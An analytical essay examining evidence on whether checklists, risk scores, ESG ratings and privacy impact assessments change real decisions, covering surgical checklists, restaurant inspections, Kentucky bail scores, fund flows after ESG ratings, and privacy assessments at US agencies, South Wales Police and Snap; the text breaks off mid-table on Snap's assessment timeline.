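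In South Carolina, hospitals could volunteer for a programme of coaching and team training built around the checklist. Deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 22% at the hospitals that completed it, and other hospitals in the state had no such fall. Urbach and Dimick reply that the programme had no overall effect on deaths in the state, and that hospitals able to finish a demanding programme differ from those that drop out. Haynes, who worked on both the Scottish and the South Carolina studies, and Gawande accept that teams with the capacity to improve are the most likely to use a checklist well, but argue that such teams still need a tool. That may be right, but it supports offering the checklist to willing hospitals more than it supports forcing it on the rest.

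Comparing patients by whether staff completed the form can be misleading, as results from a Dutch hospital illustrate. Urbach and colleagues describe a sharp fall in the odds of death among patients with a fully completed checklist. Among patients whose checklist nobody completed, the odds were 1.57 times as high as before the hospital introduced the checklist. A blank form can't make surgery more dangerous than having no form, so staff were probably leaving it blank for the sickest or most urgent patients, which may also have happened in the Norwegian trial.

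### King County's food inspections

Restaurant inspections provide a cleaner test, because Seattle and King County put only some items on a checklist. In *Do Checklists Make a Difference?* (2018), Ho, Sherman and Wyman first looked for every quantitative study of what checklists achieve. They found 79, of which 68 were about health care. They found no published evidence from aviation, although supporters of checklists often cite pilots as the model.

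King County had nearly 40 inspectors for about 10,000 food businesses, and a typical full-service restaurant needed three unannounced visits a year. Until 2005, inspectors wrote down the violations they noticed. A new form then required them to mark each "critical" item, about half of the total, as in or out of compliance. They still recorded the noncritical items from memory.

The county was rewriting its health code at the same time, so Ho and colleagues kept only the 15 items whose meaning did not change, and confirmed each match with a senior official who had worked on the change. Inspectors spent months training on the new rules but got no training on the old items or on how to use the checklist. The new format was incidental to the new code, so inspectors had no reason to think anyone was studying its effect. The data cover 95,087 inspections by 37 inspectors between 2001 and 2009.

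Citations could have changed after 2005 for many reasons, such as cleaner kitchens or stricter managers. To allow for this, Ho and colleagues used difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in citations for items that stayed off the checklist from the change for items on it. The table shows the share of inspections in which inspectors cited an average item of each kind.

| Unchanged items | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
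|---|---|---|---|
| Critical, on the checklist from 2005 | 1.2% | 1.1% | −0.1 |
| Noncritical, recorded from memory throughout | 4.4% | 4.2% | −0.2 |
| One item raised from noncritical to critical | 7.5% | 11.0% | +3.5 |

The simple estimate of the checklist's effect is therefore

(−0.1) − (−0.2) = 0.1 percentage points

This estimate assumes that citations for both groups would have changed by the same amount without the checklist. Nobody can verify that, but it is plausible because citations in both groups were flat for years before 2005. Subtracting one group's change from the other's would also hide the effect if the checklist had made inspectors more careful about everything. In that case, citations of noncritical items should have risen, but they fell slightly.

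Ho and colleagues' full analysis, which also accounts for differences between inspectors and between restaurants, found no detectable effect either. For the median item, the 95% confidence interval ran from −1.3% to 0.7%. The checklist also didn't make strict and lenient inspectors any more alike.

Ho and colleagues doubt that the inspectors were already catching every violation, because the county's inspectors cited hand-washing violations in 3% of inspections, while federal inspectors had observed them in 76% of visits in a separate study. The federal visits may have been more thorough, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Nearly all inspectors must know that cooks should wash their hands, but they may not have stayed long enough to see a violation, or may not have wanted an argument with the owner. A box marked "in" or "out" helps with neither problem, and an inspector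 can mark it "in" without looking.

### The item that became critical

The item in the last row of the table required all food workers to have safety training. The rule stayed the same, but the county reclassified it as critical and inspectors cited it much more often. If Ho and colleagues had counted it with the other critical items, citations of critical items would have appeared to roughly double after 2005, and readers might have attributed the increase to the checklist.

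They attribute the increase to the item's new prominence. This is a reasonable guess, but it rests on a single item, which the county labelled critical, moved from near the end of the form to second place, and put on the checklist, all at the same time. The checklist alone had no detectable effect on other items, but it might have helped in combination with the label. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The full analysis estimates an increase of 2.1 percentage points, smaller than the raw 3.5, and its margin of error includes a very small effect.

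More citations are an improvement only if the item deserves the attention. Ho and colleagues note that evidence is mixed on whether training every worker makes food safer. Among the 20 largest American metropolitan areas, they found six others that require this training, none of which treats it as critical. The federal model code, which King County's new form followed, classed sewage backing up into the kitchen as a breach of "good retail practices", its name for the noncritical items. Labelling an item critical seems to strongly influence where inspectors direct their attention, so a badly chosen label may do more harm than a badly chosen checklist item.

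### Florida's handheld devices

Florida gave its restaurant inspectors handheld devices that reminded them of 1,000 potential violations. Using inspection records from 2003 to 2009, Jin and Lee, in *Inspection Technology, Detection, and Compliance*, estimated that the devices led inspectors to detect 11% more violations. Restaurants may then have gradually followed the rules more closely. Use of the devices was also correlated with fewer outbreaks of food poisoning linked to restaurants.

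The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In Ho and colleagues' simplest model, the estimated effect of the checklist on the logarithm of the odds of a citation was −0.01, with a standard error of 0.07. The 95% confidence interval for the odds themselves, relative to no checklist, is therefore

exp(−0.01 ± 1.96 × 0.07) ≈ 0.86 to 1.14

For events this rare, odds are almost the same as probabilities, so the King County data rule out a large increase in citations but not an 11% increase like Florida's.

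If the effects do differ, the length of the lists could explain it. Nobody can remember 1,000 possible violations, so a device that lists them may well remind an inspector of an obscure one. King County's form had about 50 items, and by 2017 its inspectors had been in the job for a median of 15 years. The old form already had standard wording for each item. The main change in 2005 was that inspectors had to give an answer for every critical item, which adds little for someone who knows the list by heart.

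Besides reminding inspectors, the devices may have made violations quicker to record or made it easier for managers to check on inspectors. Either change would increase recorded violations even if inspectors noticed nothing new. Researchers could test this by checking which violations increased. Reminders should mostly add rare violations that inspectors tend to forget, while faster recording should add common ones too.

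### Kentucky's risk scores for bail

Kentucky required judges to consider a score when deciding whether an arrested person must put up money to leave jail before trial. A court official phones the judge, describes the case, and gets a decision within minutes.

Kentucky has used some form of risk score since 1976. The version in use from March 2011 was a weighted sum of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person had missed a court date. According to the Minneapolis Fed, a total of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Judges heard the risk level but not the points.

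In June 2011 a new law required judges to consider the risk level. It also recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason, and a couple of words on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough.

The law professor Megan Stevenson studied what happened next. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, and by more for those at low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. Ashley Spalding, research director at a Kentucky policy centre, also observed judges overriding the tool. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, which covers Virginia as well as Kentucky, reports that many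 judges ignore the recommendations.

The law therefore changed decisions, but its effect in the first few months was more than twice what remained in 2016. Overrides may not explain all of the decline. Kentucky also stopped using this version of the score in mid-2013, and the mix of people arrested may have changed over five years.

The law also introduced a recommendation at the same time as it required judges to consider the risk level. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) tries to separate the effects of these two changes using about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. It estimates that judges were already using the risk level in about 80% of cases before the law, so the requirement to consider it added fairly little.

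The recommendation applied to low-risk and moderate-risk cases but not to high-risk ones, which allowed another difference-in-differences comparison. Before the law, judges released 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. After the law, that share rose by 15 percentage points relative to the share for high-risk defendants.

Albright also looked at people just on either side of the cut-off, with 13 or 14 points. These people have nearly the same score, but after June 2011 only those with 13 got the recommendation. Crossing the cut-off then made release without money bail 12.7 percentage points more likely. Some of this gap had nothing to do with the recommendation, because judges also heard "moderate" instead of "high", and people just above the cut-off more often had an earlier felony conviction. But both of those differences existed before the law, when the gap was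 6.5 points. Subtracting gives

12.7 − 6.5 = 6.2 percentage points

That is about 40% more than the 16% of people with 14 points whom judges released without money bail. After allowing for judges who had ignored the risk level before the law, Albright puts the effect of the recommendation at 30% to 40% for people near the cut-off. The estimate of the earlier gap is imprecise because it is based on less than three months of data.

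Albright argues that a recommendation can matter even to a judge who already knows the risk level, because it offers some protection from blame. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime may face public anger, and can deflect some of it by pointing out that the law recommended release. To test this, Albright looked at people facing minor charges who had no risk factors. Judges learned almost nothing new from these people's risk level, yet release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points. Judges may also have simply wanted to do what the legislature asked, which would produce the same result. King County's inspectors were perhaps responding to something similar when they began citing a familiar rule more often after the county called it critical.

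Fear of blame can also push judges towards detention. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then soon returned to normal. The judges were probably protecting themselves, and the public gained little, since the number of released defendants who broke the rules changed little.

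Even in the first two years, Kentucky's judges didn't follow the recommendation very closely. Adding Albright's 15 percentage points to the original 31% suggests that they still required money bail in about half of the cases where the law recommended against it. Following the recommendation would have required a very large change, because about 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but before the law judges had released only 32% of all defendants without money bail. To match what judges were already doing, the legislature would have had to recommend release only for people who scored below 4, instead of below 14.

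Overrides would do less damage to the policy if judges used them to correct the score's mistakes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found little sign of this in another study of bail, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. When judges in that study overrode an algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done, and most of their overrides were no better than random. In Kentucky, though, many judges may have agreed with the score about how risky a defendant was but disagreed with the legislature about how much risk to accept. More accurate predictions wouldn't settle that disagreement, and judges could still override the policy every time by saying two words on the phone.

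## What ESG scores change in investing and in companies

Kentucky's judges had to consider a risk score before they decided, but most investors can ignore ESG scores, so any effect depends on people choosing to act on them. Savers might pick a different fund because of a score, fund managers might buy different shares, and companies might pollute less or treat their workers better. The evidence of such changes is much better for savers and fund managers than for companies.

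### From indicators to a grade

MSCI, which has the largest share of the ratings market, uses company reports, news stories and its own modelling to score companies on 37 issues, such as carbon emissions and corruption. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel explain in *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* (2023) that MSCI usually gives an issue two marks, one for how exposed the company is to a risk and one for how well it manages that risk. MSCI combines these marks and weights each issue by its estimate of the issue's financial importance. It then compares the company's total with those of industry rivals to produce a score from 0 to 10, which it divides into seven equal bands, graded from CCC to AAA.

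Because the total is a weighted sum, good marks for governance can make up for bad ones on pollution. A company's grade can also rise without any change at the company, if its competitors get worse or MSCI revises which issues it considers important.

Investors pay for ESG ratings, whereas companies pay for their own credit ratings. This removes one source of bias, since a company can't shop around for the rater that will give it the best grade. Some funds promise clients a minimum rating for every company they hold, or a minimum average across the portfolio. Academic researchers also rely on the ratings, so any errors carry over into their studies.

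### Six raters and a gold miner

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six raters' scores for the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between two raters' scores averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings. Agreement was lowest on governance, where the correlation averaged 0.30. A company in the top tenth of one rater's list could be below average on another's.

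The researchers sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water and product safety, and estimated how much weight each rater gave to each category. They then split the disagreement between two raters into three parts: scope, where only one rater covers a category; measurement, where both cover it but score the company differently; and weights, where they give categories different importance.

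One example is the mining company Barrick Gold, which Refinitiv and KLD rated differently. The table shows some differences between these two raters that could matter for a mine. The percentages cover all 924 companies.

| Source of disagreement | Example | Share for Refinitiv and KLD | Average share for all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Refinitiv has a category for taxes, and KLD doesn't | 22% | 38% |
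| Measurement | On water, Refinitiv looks at use, recycling and discharge, while KLD marks water management and water stress | 63% | 56% |
| Weights | Toxic spills count for a lot at KLD and almost nothing at Refinitiv | 15% | 6% |

Weights account for only a small share of the disagreement, which fits Dawes's finding that the exact weights often make little difference. The small share is still surprising because the raters' priorities differ so much. KLD and Moody's, for example, have none of their top three categories in common. Under another method of splitting the disagreement, scope mattered about as much as measurement, but weights still mattered little.

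ESG raters disagree even about simple facts. Anyone can look up whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board, yet two raters' scores on this have a correlation of only 0.59. On lobbying, one pair of raters' scores were negatively correlated, so companies that did well with one tended to do badly with the other.

Some of this disagreement comes from a halo effect. A rater that gives a company a high mark in one category tends to give it high marks in others, even after allowing for the company's marks from all raters. This explains about 15% of the variation in category scores. Raters may assign each analyst to whole companies instead of single issues, and an analyst who admires a company may mark it generously on everything. Scriven hoped that scoring each criterion separately would weaken the halo effect, but it evidently doesn't remove it.

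### Where savers put their money

In March 2016 the research firm Morningstar began publishing sustainability ratings of one to five globes for more than 20,000 mutual funds, which together held over $8 trillion. It averaged the ESG scores of the companies in each fund, then gave five globes to the top 10% of funds in each category and one globe to the bottom 10%.

*Do Investors Value Sustainability?* (Hartzmark and Sussman, 2019) tracked how savers and institutions moved their money in the 11 months after Morningstar first published its sustainability ratings. It estimates that the ratings brought $24 billion to $32 billion into five-globe funds, about 4% of those funds' size, and took $12 billion to $15 billion out of one-globe funds, about 6% of theirs. The ratings had no significant effect on funds with two, three or four globes. The inflow was large for five-globe funds but only 0.3%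 to 0.4% of the $8 trillion in all rated funds.

Investors' response to Morningstar's globe ratings is good evidence that a score can change decisions. Morningstar announced the ratings without warning and built them from information already available, so investors were reacting to the globes, not to news about the funds. Before the ratings came out, funds that later got one globe had been attracting similar amounts of money to funds that later got five. Morningstar also published each fund's exact percentile, which investors mostly ignored.

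Many of them may have misunderstood what they were buying. When Hartzmark and Sussman asked 482 people online what "sustainability" meant for a company, 79% included the environment, and no other answer reached 50%. But the globes also covered social issues and governance. They rated funds only against others in the same category, so an energy fund could get five globes by outscoring other energy funds. In an experiment, business students and online participants expected five-globe funds to earn higher returns at lower risk. Over the 11 months, the one-globe funds had, if anything, done better than the five-globe funds.

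The effect didn't last. Gantchev, Giannetti and Li (2023), in *Sustainability or Performance?*, studied funds close to gaining a fifth globe or falling to one. At first, their managers bought shares with high ESG scores and sold shares with low ones. The shares they bought did badly and the ones they sold did well, and investors left because of the poor returns. Within a year, a change in a fund's globes no longer affected how much money came in, and managers had stopped trading to improve their rating.

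Gantchev and colleagues conclude that most investors in ordinary funds put performance first, and probably liked the globes because they expected them to predict performance. Some small savers may not have noticed when a fund's rating changed. But Google searches for the ratings had, if anything, increased, so public interest hadn't faded.

### What fund managers buy

Funds that advertise themselves as sustainable have responded to scores for longer. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel studied 4,679 changes in MSCI's grades for American companies between 2013 and 2020. They identified ESG funds by words such as "green" and "responsible" in the names and strategies of American share funds. Two years after an upgrade, these funds owned 17.1% more of the company than just before it, and two years after a downgrade they owned 13.1% less. Both figures are relative to companies whose grades had not changed at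 the same time.

The percentages sound large because ESG funds owned little to begin with, an average of 0.064% of a company's shares before an upgrade. For a company worth $10 billion, an upgrade would increase their holdings from about $6.4 million to $7.5 million.

The slow response suggests that managers were mainly keeping their portfolios within the rules they had promised to follow. If they had thought an upgrade revealed something new about a company's profits, they would presumably have bought the shares at once. They also seemed to care more about the grade than the underlying score. A company could move from BB to BBB by raising its score from 4.2 to 4.4, since the boundary is at about 4.3, and larger improvements attracted no detectable extra investment.

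Of the five raters the study tested, only MSCI's ratings explained what American ESG funds held. Disagreement among raters therefore dilutes the effect less than one might expect. But in the 2014 comparison, MSCI and KLD agreed least with the other raters, so ESG funds might have bought quite different companies if they had followed a different rater.

General promises seem to do less than specific rules. Investors who sign the UN-backed Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI) commit to taking ESG issues into account, and by the end of 2021 the signatories managed over $120 trillion. *Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?* (Gibson Brandon, Glossner and colleagues, 2022) found that signatories outside the United States held companies with better ESG scores than other investors did. In the United States, the companies signatories held scored no better than those held by other investors,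 and scored worse when the signatory had recently performed badly, served ordinary savers or joined late.

The ESG scores of companies held by American signatories didn't improve after the signatories invested, so it seems hard to argue that these investors buy badly rated companies in order to improve them. Signatories elsewhere held companies with better scores, but this doesn't prove that signing changed anything, since investors who already held highly rated companies may have been keener to sign. Matos (2023), one of the study's authors, advises savers not to rely on the PRI label alone.

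The difference between ESG funds and American signatories probably has a lot to do with what each has promised. Clients can check whether a fund has kept a promise to hold nothing rated below BBB. A manager who promises to take ESG issues into account can sincerely consider a bad score and still buy the shares without breaking that promise.

### Do good scores help, or do good companies get them?

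Share prices also moved after MSCI changed a grade. In the year after a downgrade, a company's shares returned 2.37 percentage points less than Berg, Heeb and Kölbel's model predicted, and the shortfall peaked at 3.78 points after 19 months. Upgrades raised returns by less, and the effect took longer to appear.

Studies of ESG scores have a selection problem. A company with excellent managers may treat its staff well, publish thorough reports and make more money than its rivals. It would then have both a high score and a high share price, even if no investor had looked at the score. Simply comparing AAA companies with CCC ones therefore can't separate the effect of the rating from the effect of good management.

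Berg, Heeb and Kölbel dealt with this by comparing each company with itself before and after its rating changed. If gradually improving management explained the results, ESG funds' holdings should have started to rise before the upgrade, but they showed no clear trend in the year before it. A sudden scandal could both cause a downgrade and drive ESG funds away, but controlling for major scandals in the press made little difference to the results for holdings.

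The price results are harder to attribute to ESG funds alone. For a company worth $10 billion, the shortfall after a downgrade is about $240 million in a year, while ESG funds would have sold less than $1 million of its shares. Either many other investors also reacted to the rating, or something else was lowering the price. The researchers do not determine which.

Changes in a rater's method also help separate the effect of a score from selection, because they can change a company's score even when the company hasn't changed. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel cite a study by Rzeznik, Hanley and Pelizzon of a major change in Sustainalytics' method. Share prices shifted for the companies whose ratings changed most, but the effect had faded after five months. Investors therefore seem to react to the score itself, though perhaps only briefly.

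Raters sometimes revise old scores, which can also mislead researchers. If a rater raises a company's 2015 score in 2018, after the company has grown, a researcher who downloads the data later will see a high score followed by growth. Kräussl, Rauh and Stefanova (2025), in *Is ESG a Sideshow?*, avoided this by using the scores investors could see at the time. They warn that researchers using an ordinary ratings product could wrongly conclude that higher scores lead companies to expand.

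### Operations or paperwork?

If a low rating makes it more expensive for a company to raise money, we would expect the company to invest less than its rivals, or clean up to get a better rating. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel found no effect on spending on buildings and equipment in the two years after a change in grade. That may be too short a time for a new factory, but Kräussl and colleagues found no effect on this spending either. They did find that companies issued more shares and borrowed less after their scores rose, presumably because investors were willing to pay more for the shares. The environmental part of the score accounted for the whole effect.

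After a downgrade, companies' marks for environmental management also didn't improve, and their marks for social issues kept falling. Only their governance marks rose, and these fell again after upgrades. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel think managers fixed governance because it is cheap and uncontroversial. Chance could also explain part of this. MSCI is more likely to upgrade a company just after an unusually high mark, and the next mark tends to be lower. The average governance mark jumped from 5.45 to 6.19 at the time of an upgrade, so some decline afterwards is unsurprising.

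Other research is more encouraging. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel cite a 2022 study, also by Gantchev, Giannetti and Li, in which companies around the world improved their environmental and social practices after bad press. They also cite work by Briere and Ramelli, who found that green companies invested more when demand for green shares was high. Neither study tested the effect of a rating change. That difference may matter, because press coverage can identify a specific problem, such as a polluted river, while a company may be downgraded only because its rivals improved.

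ESG scores may also reward companies more for describing their practices than for changing them. The category weights estimated in *Aggregate Confusion* give some idea of the incentive. Each weight is the number of standard deviations a rating rises when a company does one standard deviation better in that category.

| Rater | Paperwork | Greenhouse gas emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Refinitiv | 0.107 (quality of reporting) | 0.002 |
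| Sustainalytics | 0.123 (quality of reporting) | 0.048 |
| Moody's | 0.187 (environmental policy) | 0.033 |

These weights are from 2014, and other categories, such as energy use, partly overlap with emissions. A good environmental policy may also lead to real emissions cuts. But a manager who wanted a better rating quickly would probably have started with what Edelman calls symbolic compliance, by changing the policy and the annual report, which costs much less than changing a power station.

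This is evidence about companies' incentives, and a different study would have to show how they behaved. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel measured conduct using MSCI's scores, which rely partly on what companies disclose, so even the improvement in governance could be an improvement in reporting. A better test would compare rating changes with data the company doesn't report itself, such as satellite measurements of its emissions or inspectors' records of its accidents.

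ESG funds don't strengthen companies' incentive to improve. After a company's rating was upgraded, they bought about as much of its stock whether or not its management practices had improved. A company can therefore gain as much from a competitor's decline as from its own improvement. Even if it does improve, other raters may not agree that it has.

### The EU's rules for raters

Since 2 July 2026, EU Regulation 2024/3005 has put ESG raters operating in the EU under the direct supervision of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), according to ESMA's *ESG Rating Providers*. The law firm Linklaters says that existing raters, other than small ones, had to notify ESMA by 2 August if they wanted to continue, and apply for authorisation or recognition by 2 November.

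More detailed rules followed in July. A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on transparency and integrity of ESG rating activities* (2026) describes two sets. One specifies what raters must disclose to the public, their customers and the companies they rate. The other specifies how raters must keep their ratings separate from their other business, which matters if a rater also sells services to those companies. ESMA can fine raters, and A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on fees and fines for ESG rating providers* (2026) describes the procedure. Mondaq reports that financial firms that issue their own ESG ratings to others must also disclose information about those ratings on their websites.

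Disclosure should help investors see why two ratings differ. It will help most with scope and weights, since a rater can publish its categories and their weights. Measurement, the largest source of disagreement, is harder to disclose because it depends on hundreds of indicators and on analysts' judgement. An investor who learns that two raters both give water a weight of 3% still won't know why one gave Barrick a better mark for it.

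More agreement among raters could encourage more people to use the scores. Janssen and Zhang (2025), in *Do retail investors care about ESG ratings?*, found that when raters disagree, small investors with few green assets become significantly less likely to invest sustainably, while committed ESG investors are less affected. Researchers can now check whether the average correlation between raters rises above its 2014 level of 0.54. A rise wouldn't necessarily mean the ratings had become more accurate, because raters can also agree by copying each other.

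## What privacy impact assessments change in system design

A privacy impact assessment is done inside the organisation, ideally before the system exists, when changes are still easy to make. It therefore has a better chance of changing the design than an ESG rating, which comes from an outsider with no say in what the company builds. However, the people who write the assessment often want the project to go ahead.

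### From trigger to regulator

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), sets out the procedure in Articles 35 and 36. The UK kept almost the same text when it left the EU. For the city that wants cameras to read number plates and charge for parking, the steps would be:

1. Decide whether the cameras are likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. If they are, the city must write an assessment before it switches them on.
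2. Describe what the cameras record, who receives the data and why.
3. Assess whether the city needs all this data, or could charge for parking with less.
4. Assess the risks to drivers, such as an employee looking up where a former partner parks.
5. Set out measures against those risks, such as deleting plate numbers after a day.
6. Consult the data protection regulator if a high risk remains. The regulator normally has up to eight weeks to give written advice, and it can also ban the use of the data.

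The organisation responsible for the data writes the assessment. It must ask its data protection officer for advice if it has one, but the officer has no veto. Managers decide whether to proceed unless the regulator intervenes. The GDPR doesn't generally require the organisation to publish the assessment, so outsiders often can't compare it with the finished system.

An organisation's duty to consult the regulator depends on how it grades its own risks. In practice, regulators look at the risk left after measures to reduce it, although Article 36's phrase "in the absence of measures" seems to cover any project that starts out high-risk. A city can start at once if it grades the remaining risk "medium", but has to wait if it grades it "high". A low number of consultations would therefore be hard to interpret, because organisations may have reduced their risks or just graded them too low.

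### One duty, two departments

American federal agencies have had a similar duty since 2002. They must assess privacy before they develop or buy a computer system that holds identifiable information, and publish the assessment if practicable. *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) compares two departments that wanted to put radio-frequency identification (RFID) chips, which a machine can read without contact, into travel documents.

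The State Department planned a passport with an RFID chip holding the owner's photograph and the details printed in the passport. Its privacy impact assessment was under two pages long and mentioned neither RFID nor any privacy risk. Staff had discussed "skimming", in which a stranger secretly reads the chip, as early as January 2003, but the department didn't request tests until February 2005, months after it finished the assessment. That same month it proposed a rule without encryption, arguing that the chip held only what anyone could read on the page.

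The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wanted to put chips in the forms that foreign visitors carry across land borders, to record when they left. Each chip would hold only a number linked to a database. The department's two privacy impact assessments ran to 8 and 33 pages and charted threats and countermeasures. Its chief privacy officer, Nuala O'Connor Kelly, also met privacy and immigration groups, and Bamberger and Mulligan report that the final design reflected issues raised in those meetings.

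| | State Department | Homeland Security |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing | Civil servants who handled privacy compliance | Lawyers, technologists and other specialists, some of them placed inside individual programmes |
| Authority | A senior official with privacy added to other duties | A privacy officer required by statute, who reported directly to the head of the department |
| Outside scrutiny | No comparable committee | Reports to Congress, and an advisory committee of outside experts |

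Bamberger and Mulligan think these differences explain why DHS took the duty more seriously. The advisory committee probably explains less than they suggest, because DHS announced the committee's first members in February 2005, after both assessments.

The departments look more alike if we compare changes to the design instead of the quality of the paperwork. The State Department eventually added shielding to the passport's cover, a code that locks the chip, and encryption, and the launch slipped by a year. These design changes were more specific than any Bamberger and Mulligan describe at DHS, and they followed public criticism, not a careful assessment. A proper assessment might have led to them sooner. It might also have led the department to address whether a passport needed a radio chip at all, which it never did.

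DHS abandoned its chips in 2007. Bamberger and Mulligan believe the assessment process contributed greatly to that decision. But the department said it dropped the chips because they couldn't do their main job. Congressional auditors had found that the system couldn't confirm that the person leaving was the one who had entered.

The two cases show that the same legal duty can produce very different assessments, but not whether staffing, authority or scrutiny mattered most, because DHS had more of all three. DHS was also a new department without settled routines, and its chips held less personal data. Either difference may have affected the assessments too.

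The State Department's thin passport assessment seems to have been typical. CDT (2008), a digital rights group, told the Senate that most of the department's assessments were one or two pages long, compared with 25 to 35 at DHS. But by the agencies' own figures, DHS lacked a complete or current assessment for 76% of the systems that needed one, while the State Department reported having them for 151% of its systems, apparently because it counted differently. Ranking the agencies by completion would have put the State Department far ahead. *APA Comments*, from the campaign group EPIC, also names DHS among the agencies that failed to meet the duty.

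Comparing DHS system designs from before and after Kelly left would be a better test, because it would hold the department constant. After Kelly left, the post stood empty for ten months, the next privacy officer had less experience in privacy policy, and a new department head moved authority to a central policy office. Bamberger and Mulligan describe these changes but don't measure their effect on designs.

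### Privacy officers and engineers

Bamberger and Mulligan also studied companies in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). They interviewed chief privacy officers and found that powerful officers, particularly in the United States and Germany, got privacy considered during product design.

For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), the law professor Ari Waldman interviewed engineers and other technologists, as well as lawyers who draft privacy notices, and found that privacy played little part in design. The technologists tended to understand privacy narrowly, for instance as keeping data secure. In a later article, *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman used Edelman's idea of symbolic compliance to argue that companies had turned privacy law into documents and procedures, including impact assessments, that took the place of protecting users. In *Industry Unbound* (2021), based on fieldwork in the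 technology industry, Waldman added that company routines can lead even employees who care about privacy to help collect more data.

Both accounts could be right about the people they cover. A privacy officer may get a project dropped before any engineer hears of it. An engineer told to delete records after 30 days may not know that the instruction came from a privacy review. But privacy officers have reason to overrate their influence, and Bamberger and Mulligan sought out leaders in the field, who were probably more effective than most. Waldman's findings are harder to dismiss as self-promotion, though they don't show how often privacy reviews change products across the industry.

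The two sides disagree less about remedies. Bamberger and Mulligan's privacy officers stressed placing privacy specialists inside business units, and Waldman wants privacy built into engineers' own work. Neither side would expect much from a form that a lawyer fills in after the engineers have finished.

### Facial recognition in South Wales

Outside pressure can make an empty procedure matter. Bamberger and Mulligan point out that many American agencies resisted environmental impact assessment until courts began halting projects and a White House council issued detailed rules. When they wrote, nobody had yet challenged a privacy impact assessment in an American court.

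Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, brought such a challenge in Britain. South Wales Police had been testing live facial recognition since 2017, scanning crowds and comparing each face with a watchlist. In about 50 deployments the force may have scanned 500,000 faces, almost all belonging to people it had no interest in. Bridges lost in the High Court in 2019 but won in the Court of Appeal in 2020 (*R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*).

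The scanning was unlawful because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force had assumed that the scanning was lawful, so its data protection impact assessment didn't deal with the risks this discretion created. A longer assessment based on the same assumption would have failed too. The Court of Appeal's *Order* (2020) treats the failed assessment as "a consequence" of the wider breach. The judges didn't find that the force had been careless with the assessment, and they rejected some of the criticisms of it, noting that the force had explained how the system worked, stated that it meant to process as many people as possible, and discussed the right to private life.

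The force also lost on a separate duty to consider equality, which the judges said was "not a question of ticking boxes". It had written only an "initial" equality assessment, in April 2017, and had never checked whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer wouldn't release details of the training data. A police officer had reviewed 290 alerts and reported seeing no bias.

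| | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 64 | 124 | 66% |
| Women | 18 | 84 | 82% |

In the table, the software appears to do worse on women, although many of their false alerts involved just two women on the watchlist whose faces it matched too easily. But as the judges pointed out, nobody knew who had walked past without setting off an alert. The fairest measure is the number of false alerts divided by the number of people scanned. If 60% of the faces scanned were men's, the rates would be about equal, since 124/60 ≈ 84/40. If the share of men was lower, the software wrongly flagged men at a higher rate than women, and if it was higher, the reverse. The force deleted unmatched faces immediately to protect privacy, so it couldn't calculate the rates afterwards and needed a separate test with volunteers.

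The court made declarations but didn't order the force to stop using the cameras. The force still kept them out of regular use until 2023, though the pandemic had also cancelled many of the events where it would have used them. Before then it resumed trial deployments, and Police Professional's *South Wales Police to resume trial deployments of live facial recognition technology* quotes an officer saying that nothing in the judgment "fundamentally undermined" its use of the technology. In 2022 the College of Policing, which sets standards for forces in England and Wales, issued guidance on watchlists and locations, the two matters the court had criticised.

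After tests of the software, South Wales Police announced a full return to facial recognition cameras in April 2023, according to ITV News' *South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition cameras* (2023). The National Physical Laboratory had found no statistically significant differences between groups if the police set the matching threshold at 0.6 or higher. At lower settings, the software wrongly flagged Black people more often. The Police and Crime Commissioner for South Wales' *Equitability Testing for LFR* (2025) reports that further tests were commissioned under operational conditions.

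These were real changes, because the police now had rules on whom to look for and evidence on where to set the threshold. Both came from the lawsuit, not from the original assessments. But the duty to assess made the lawsuit much easier to win. Bridges had no evidence that this particular software was biased, and didn't need any, because the force had a duty to find out whether it was.

The force's paperwork has improved. It has published assessments of 75 and 90 pages for two other uses of facial recognition. The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gave its live system a "high" assurance rating in the *South Wales Police and Gwent Police Data protection audit report* (2025). The auditors found that the force consulted the right people when writing assessments and collected only the data it needed. The main faults they listed were inconsistent records of how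 long it kept data and overdue document reviews. They interviewed staff and watched demonstrations as well as reading files, so the audit is better evidence than a count of completed forms, but they didn't try to identify decisions that an assessment had changed.

### Snap's five assessments

Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat, wrote five versions of a privacy impact assessment in nine months for My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) lets readers compare the versions with what happened to the product.

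| Date in 2023 | Assessment | Product and regulator |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | First version | Launch to paying subscribers three days later |
| 13 April | Second version | Launch to all UK users six days later |
| 19 May | Third version | ICO formally demands every version |
| 26 May | Fourth version | Snap starts handing them over |
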